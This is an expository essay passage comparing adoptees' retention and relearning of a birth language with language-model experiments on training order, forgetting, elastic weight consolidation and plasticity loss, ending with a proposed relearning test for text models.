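Pallier and colleagues tested what adoptees could still recognise of their birth language. Another approach is to give adoptees a little training in that language and compare how fast they and other people learn it. This is the closest human counterpart to a trigger-exposure experiment, because a small exposure may reveal knowledge that an ordinary test misses.

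Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017), in *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention*, recruited 29 Dutch adults adopted from Korea as children, and 29 Dutch controls of similar age and education. They trained everyone to distinguish three Korean consonants that sound much like "t" to a Dutch listener. In Korean, these consonants distinguish the words for "daughter", "moon" and "mask". Participants completed 13 sessions of 75 trials each over 10 to 12 days. In each trial they heard an invented word, chose one of the three consonants, and learned whether they were right.

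Both groups did equally badly at the start. The adoptees then improved faster, most clearly between the first test and the one halfway through. About half of them had left Korea at three to five months, before they could speak, and they gained as much from the training as those who had left at 17 months or later. The adoptees were no better than the controls at judging whether two sounds from various languages were the same, so a generally sharper ear probably doesn't explain the result. Short visits to Korea probably don't explain it either, because about half of each group had made one.

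The training supplied the distinction between the consonants, so the adoptees were relearning it with help. The evidence for their earlier knowledge is the difference in learning speed, as it was for the medical codes that a language model already partly knew.

That difference can disappear with more exposure. In *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (2017), Choi, Cutler and Broersma mention a study of university students who had been learning Korean for about two years. Those adopted from Korea were no better at hearing Korean sounds than their classmates, who may have caught up. Two other experiments support this explanation. Adults who had heard Hindi or Zulu in childhood improved more than controls during short training on that language's sounds. Children adopted from India performed like other American children before brief training and outperformed them afterwards.

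Choi and colleagues also recorded their participants pronouncing the Korean consonants, which they had not practised saying. Korean listeners identified the consonants about equally well in both groups' early recordings, but more accurately in the adoptees' later recordings than in the other group's. This advantage was significant when the analysis compared scores listener by listener, but not when it compared the speakers, who varied widely. The evidence that early knowledge helps people pronounce a language is therefore weaker than the evidence that it helps them hear one.

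Sometimes researchers can find traces of an early language without any training. Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021), in *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, studied 19 young adults who had moved from China to Sweden at an average age of 18 months. While watching a silent film, they heard a repeated syllable that occasionally changed in tone, which distinguishes words in Chinese, or in vowel, which distinguishes words in Swedish. The brain produces a small electrical response to such changes even when the listener isn't paying attention. This response was larger for the tone than for the vowel in both the adoptees and native Chinese speakers. In native Swedish speakers, it was about the same for both changes.

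Some of these adoptees had visited China briefly or had Chinese lessons during their first school years, so their exposure had not always ended completely at adoption. Neuroscience News' *Finding ‘Lost’ Languages in the Brain* describes a similar result from Montreal, where researchers scanned 48 girls aged 9 to 17 as they listened to Chinese sounds. One group had been adopted from China as infants and now spoke only French, but their brain activity resembled that of girls who spoke both Chinese and French.

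These findings mean we can't assume that adoptees have lost every trace of their first language. Pallier's idea about interference could still be right, since a faint trace of a language may interfere much less than daily use of it. Norrman and colleagues found that adoptees with stronger responses to Chinese tones tended to have stronger responses to Swedish vowels too, which they take as evidence that the old language doesn't interfere with the new one. However, both control groups showed the same tendency, so it may only mean that some people's brains respond more strongly to any change in sound.

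All of this evidence concerns sounds. On a test of Korean words that a young child would know, Choi and colleagues' adoptees scored 46% and the controls 48%, so the adoptees showed no sign of remembering any vocabulary. Neither group received retraining on the words before this test, and the same adoptees had also shown no sign of remembering the consonants before their training began.

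## Where does the comparison with critical periods fail for language models?

Language models don't show the two patterns that a critical period is supposed to explain in people. People who start a second language late tend to learn it less well, but models that start late learn it about as well as models that start early, and sometimes slightly better. People also tend to keep their first language after long exposure to it ends, whereas models forget most of theirs once training on it stops, even if that training was long. Early training can still have lasting effects on a neural network, and very long training can make the network harder to adapt, but neither effect closely resembles the human one.

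### Two languages, early or late

Constantinescu and colleagues trained language models from scratch on pairs of languages and varied when training on the second language began. They used GPT-2 (137 million parameters), which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa (125 million), which fills in missing tokens. In the main experiment, the first language was German or Finnish and the second was English. The training data for each language was 600 million tokens of film subtitles, books and Wikipedia articles, and the models trained on each set six times.

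| Order of training | Person it stands for | English at the end |
|---|---|---|
| English only, from two different sets of text | Someone with one language | Best |
| Both languages from the start, in alternate batches | Someone bilingual from birth | Slightly worse than in the next row |
| First language, then only English | Someone who emigrates and stops using their first language | Slightly better than in the row above |
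| First language, then both | Someone who emigrates and keeps using it | Worse than in the row above for GPT-2, better for RoBERTa |
| First language, then only English, with a penalty on changing the model | Someone whose brain has become less plastic | Much worse |

Models that learned both languages from the start did not end up with better English than models that learned English second, as they should have if the models had a human-like critical period. The English-only models did best, but they were trained on twice as much English as the others, so their lead doesn't show that a first language interferes with learning a second. The researchers also tried 48 passes through each language, which made the second group start English much later. An early start still gave no advantage, although the researchers ran each condition only once.

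To study forgetting, the researchers trained models on English first and then on German or Finnish. The models' ability to predict English text collapsed soon after the English training stopped, and almost none of it seemed to remain. Mixing English into the later training prevented the loss completely. In the 48-pass experiment, the models learned German or Finnish first, and that language also deteriorated badly, so longer training on it hadn't prevented forgetting.

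English scores fell less on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, than on the other tests. A model is fine-tuned on English examples before it is scored on GLUE, so it has a chance to relearn. Constantinescu and colleagues think this probably explains the smaller drop. Their other tests involved no new training and may have exaggerated how much the models had lost.

If the bilingual GPT-2 models count as having mastered a language, they are counterexamples to the idea that entrenchment is inevitable. They scored about 75% on BLiMP, a test of which of two similar sentences is grammatical. Guessing would give 50%, and people agree with the official answers 89% of the time. The researchers restarted the learning rate when the second language began, as developers normally do before fine-tuning, and this may have restored some plasticity that the models had lost.

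Constantinescu and colleagues therefore conclude that learning a first language does not always produce critical period effects, so something else may be needed to explain them in people. This is only weak evidence that brain maturation explains them, since people may learn differently from GPT-2.

### Single rules, sounds and late first languages

An average over many kinds of sentence could hide a human-like effect in a few of them. In *Probing for experience-driven critical period effects in a large language model*, Muller, Lin and colleagues (2025) separately checked the grammatical rules that earlier studies had tested in people. The model's learning pattern varied from rule to rule, but they mostly found no human-like effects.

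A foreign accent is the best-known sign that someone learned a language late, but models that read text don't have accents. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) therefore trained a speech model, HuBERT, on recordings of parents talking to small children. They saved ten copies of the model at different points between 5,000 and 120,000 steps of training on Japanese or French, then trained each copy on English for 120,000 steps. In the test, the model had to match a recording of a word such as "dig" to another speaker's "dig" and not to "dog".

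Copies that started English later generally did as well as the others or better. When English came first, copies with more English training forgot more of it afterwards, while those with very little kept improving at English as they learned the other language. So the results for speech also went against the human pattern. The method may have favoured late starters, because HuBERT learns by predicting labels and the researchers generated the labels for the second language from each saved copy. A copy with only 5,000 steps of training probably produced poor labels.

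The strongest human evidence for critical periods comes from deaf people who were first exposed to any language late, and none of these experiments tests that case. Constantinescu and colleagues left it out because a model would need some non-linguistic experience before its first language, and their models learned only from text.

*Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition* (Mita, Yoshida and Oseki, 2025) models first-language learning, but it varies the learner's memory rather than its starting age. The study tested Elissa Newport's suggestion that children learn grammar well because their limited memory restricts them to short, basic patterns. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on five million words of speech to children, with a penalty on attention to distant words that they relaxed over ten passes through the data.

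Models whose memory grew during training scored 62.2% on a grammar test where guessing gives 50%, compared with 56.5% for models with no memory limit and 56.8% for models with a fixed limit. The improvement was uneven. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 43.1% on sentences that leave out a repeated word, and every model was close to guessing on subject–verb agreement. A memory that grows during training can apparently help a learner that starts from the beginning, but this experiment doesn't show whether a late start does harm, because every model began at the same point.

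### Making a model resist change

Constantinescu and colleagues did produce human-like effects when they deliberately reduced the models' plasticity. They used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed to stop networks from forgetting old tasks. Many different settings of a large network's parameters can do a task equally well. There is therefore a good chance that some solution to a new task lies close to the solution for the old one, and EWC keeps the network nearby while it learns. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

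total loss = loss on the new task + the sum over all parameters of (λ/2) × F × (θ − θ*)²

Here θ* is a parameter's value after the old task and θ is its current value. F is an estimate of how much the network's output on the old task depends on that parameter, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each parameter back towards its old value and is stiffer for more important parameters.

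In an invented example, λ is 1 and two parameters each move by 0.1. If F is 4 for the first, its penalty is ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02. If F is 0.01 for the second, its penalty is 0.00005, which is 400 times smaller. Training therefore tends to store the new task in parameters like the second one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on several versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another, with the pixels scrambled differently in each. Ordinary training on a new version destroyed performance on the old ones. Penalizing changes to all parameters equally preserved more of the old tasks but left too little freedom to learn the new one. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes more heavily for parameters that matter more to the old tasks, allowed the network to learn the new version while retaining the old ones.

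Constantinescu and colleagues switched the penalty on once, after the models had finished training on their first language. The models then kept much of that language and learned English much less well, so one change produced both human effects. But a penalty strong enough to keep the first language at its original level raised the loss on English by roughly 1.5 nats, which means the model typically gave the correct token only about 22% of the probability it would otherwise have given. With a weak penalty, the models learned English better but lost their first language.

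The researchers chose the penalty strength at which both languages ended at about the same level. Training for 48 passes did not help much with the second language, because the penalty limited how well the models could learn it, not just how fast. The researchers didn't compare these models with people who had started a language late, so we know only that the effects go in the same direction. The experiment shows that a sudden loss of plasticity would be enough to produce both effects. It can't show what causes the loss in people, because the researchers imposed it on the models.

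### Image networks with a critical period

Some networks do develop critical periods without any such penalty. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks to recognise objects in small photographs, which they blurred at first to imitate the vision of a child born with cataracts. Every network then trained for 160 more passes on clear images. Networks that had trained on blurred images for more than about 40 to 60 passes never caught up, and their error rates were up to three times that of a network that had seen clear images throughout.

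In another version, the blur lasted 40 passes and began at different times. The networks were most sensitive around pass 30, while they were still improving quickly. A late blur did little or no harm. Kittens with one eye covered for 10 to 12 days show a similar rise and fall in sensitivity with age.

How well networks recovered depended heavily on the type of disturbance. They recovered quickly from a period of upside-down images or shuffled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting damage, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but from blurred photographs it learns, incorrectly, that they have no fine detail.

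The researchers also tracked the total of F, the measure of importance that EWC uses. It rose quickly early in training, then fell while accuracy was still improving. A network trained on blurred images came to depend mostly on its last layer. Ending the blur early shifted this dependence back towards the middle layers, but ending it late hardly changed the balance. The critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate, so a falling learning rate can't be the whole cause.

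Later work found similar effects in other networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports them in models simple enough to analyse mathematically. In these models, the effects depend on the network's depth, the structure of the data and competition between sources of information. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) studied networks that combine two inputs. After a long enough disturbance, the researchers could no longer recover usable information from the suppressed input.

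Training first on blurred photographs does a network permanent harm, but training first on another language does not do the same to a language model. One likely reason is that a model that learns German first picks up a good deal that is useful for English, while a network trained on blurred images learns to ignore what it will later need. Even a programming language may be a helpful start. When Constantinescu and colleagues tried eleven first languages with 100 million tokens each, models that began with Java did better on English grammar than those that began with most of the human languages, though the differences may be random.

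A change of language may also resemble turning the images upside down more than blurring them, because it rearranges familiar elements. That explanation works better for grammar than for speech, because similar consonants differ only in fine detail, and Koga and colleagues still found no critical period for sounds.

The image experiments are closer to late first-language learning, since both involve missing or poor input at the start, but that isn't a good match either. In the image networks, meaningless input did less harm than misleading input, whereas among deaf people who started signing late, those with no earlier language did worse than those who already had a different one.

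### When training goes on too long

A network can also lose plasticity gradually, without any early disturbance. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on one task after another. With standard methods, the networks became steadily worse at learning new tasks, until they learned no better than a shallow network.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same decline in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that stores the vocabulary. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded its average loss during that training, and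 discarded it.

At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, and the largest model's average loss fell by more than 1.5%. Eventually the trend reversed in every model, after the first cycle in the two smallest and after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters. Training on all eight languages mixed together led to a similar decline in performance in the three small models tested, so abrupt changes of language weren't the only cause.

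They fitted a formula to the point at which the decline began:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.827

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion.

These are long extrapolations, and a model can still learn a lot after a decline begins. Llama 3 8B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, well past the predicted start of the decline at about 10 trillion. Yet its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, learned within 20 passes about 70% of the medical codes it had shown no earlier knowledge of. The effect on humans who learn late looks much larger, although nobody has measured the two on the same scale.

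The causes of plasticity loss are unclear. If entrenchment is the cause, we would expect to find units that have stopped responding. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that over 95% of the units in one layer of their 53-million-parameter model had become nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three they examined closely, and its share of inactive units did not keep rising.

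Very long pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After the same instruction training, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on reasoning and knowledge tests, which put it roughly level with a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

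Springer and colleagues attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. When they added equal random noise to the parameters of small models, those with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. A lower rate reduces the damage but may also prevent the model from learning the new task well. Springer and colleagues did not see the problem in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which fits the later formula from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues.

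Overtraining makes a model harder to fine-tune, but it doesn't look like entrenchment. An entrenched learner should keep what it knows and resist learning anything new. The overtrained models lost more of what they knew than less-trained models did when their parameters changed by the same amount.

Training settings also affect how adaptable a model remains. One such setting is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Many developers set it to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different values and then fine-tuned them. In a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the best predictions of ordinary text, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. With only 20 tokens per parameter, the best value for fine-tuning was 1.0. Hernandez-Garcia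 and colleagues used 0.1, so their models might have stayed adaptable for longer with a higher value.

The order of the training data matters too. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that a mixture with 80% code gave the best coding performance when introduced early in pretraining, but that large proportions of code did harm when introduced late. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports that training on abstract, non-linguistic data helped most before language pretraining, helped less in the middle of it, and gave no average improvement in question answering after it. This pattern could arise because language training builds on the abstract data, in which case the result depends on order and not on a loss of plasticity.

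*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) comes closer to the idea of a critical period. It proposes mixing a few examples of later material into training from the beginning, before early learning takes over the network's capacity. Models with plenty of capacity either recovered without these early examples or needed very few of them.

That agrees with the other language-model results, in which larger models lose plasticity later. It also fits Constantinescu and colleagues' suggestion that older studies found entrenchment because their networks were tiny. But in the image networks, adding layers made the critical period more severe.

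### The analogy point by point

Critical periods are tied to age, and a model has no age apart from its training. A model stored for ten years will be as plastic as it was before. A child keeps aging even without hearing any language, so the critical period can still end. A model's learning-rate schedule is its closest equivalent to a biological clock, but developers can restart it whenever they want.

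Using training steps as a stand-in for age can also confuse the effect of a late start with the effect of less practice, an old problem in human studies. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), training lasts 64,000 steps and the second language begins at step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000. A model that starts the second language at step 48,000 has only a quarter of the training left, so a low final score might mean that it had too little practice. Constantinescu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving early and late starters the same amount of each language.

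If there is a human critical period, it ends without anyone choosing to end it. A language model can keep learning after pretraining unless developers restrict further change, for example with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), although very long training can reduce its ability to learn. Training might still bring out a latent capability even in a model that had lost much of its plasticity, because this can take a change to only a few parameters. Critical periods also concern how well a learner can acquire something new, whereas most trigger-exposure experiments are designed to detect capabilities the model already has.

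In theories of parameter setting, children have a set of grammatical options before they hear any language. A language model instead starts with random weights and gets its options from its training text, which is why filtering that text can remove them. A network's design does make some patterns easier to learn than others, but similar designs work well on images and protein structures, so little of this bias is specific to language. Many researchers also doubt that children have innate grammatical options, so the analogy would rest on a disputed theory.

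A small exposure after pretraining has no real counterpart in how a child learns a first language. The child begins without any language, while a modern model has usually processed trillions of tokens before anyone shows it 20 worked solutions. If learning a first language corresponds to any stage of a model's training, it is pretraining. Even so, Mita and colleagues cite an estimate that language models need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as people to reach comparable performance. To imitate a child's earliest experience, researchers would have to give the 20 solutions to an untrained network, which would almost certainly learn nothing useful from them.

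Each child also grows up only once, so nobody can find out how a woman who moved abroad at 14 would have spoken if she had moved at 5. Researchers have to compare different people, who also differ in schooling, family and motivation. With a model, they can start from any saved checkpoint, try one exposure, discard the result and try another. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues could test the same model on Vietnamese dozens of times, each time starting from a checkpoint that had not yet learned Vietnamese. If a late checkpoint has become hard to train, developers can go back to an earlier one.

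The copies aren't separate individuals, though, so they can't show whether a model from another pretraining run would respond the same way. Koga and colleagues used ten checkpoints for each pair of languages, but only two random seeds.

Language models differ most from people in how they forget. Adults rarely lose their first language completely, but more training on their first language did not protect the models from forgetting it, and in HuBERT it made the forgetting worse. Researchers who want a bilingual model usually have to keep training it on both languages, as in the study of crosslinguistic influence.

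### What survives the comparison

The idea that a learner selects among available options still applies to language models, as long as we don't claim that the options are innate. A single example can be enough for a simulated child to set a word order, or for a model to work out what kind of answer a user wants. In both cases, the same example can help much less when the learner is further from the answer.

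The comparison also holds for faster relearning, which I think is its most useful part. With both the Korean adoptees and the medical codes, a measured amount of training revealed what an ordinary test had missed. Language models may also keep more of a forgotten language than ordinary tests suggest. The smaller drop on GLUE is some evidence for this, and *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a search for traces of a forgotten language in neural speech models.

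Researchers could run the adoptee experiment directly on text models. They would give a small amount of English both to models that had learned English and then apparently lost it during training on German, and to models trained only on German. Both groups should have had the same total training, so that any difference in learning speed came from the earlier English. The test doesn't require a critical period, and unlike the studies of adoptees, it could use checkpoints with exactly known amounts of early exposure.
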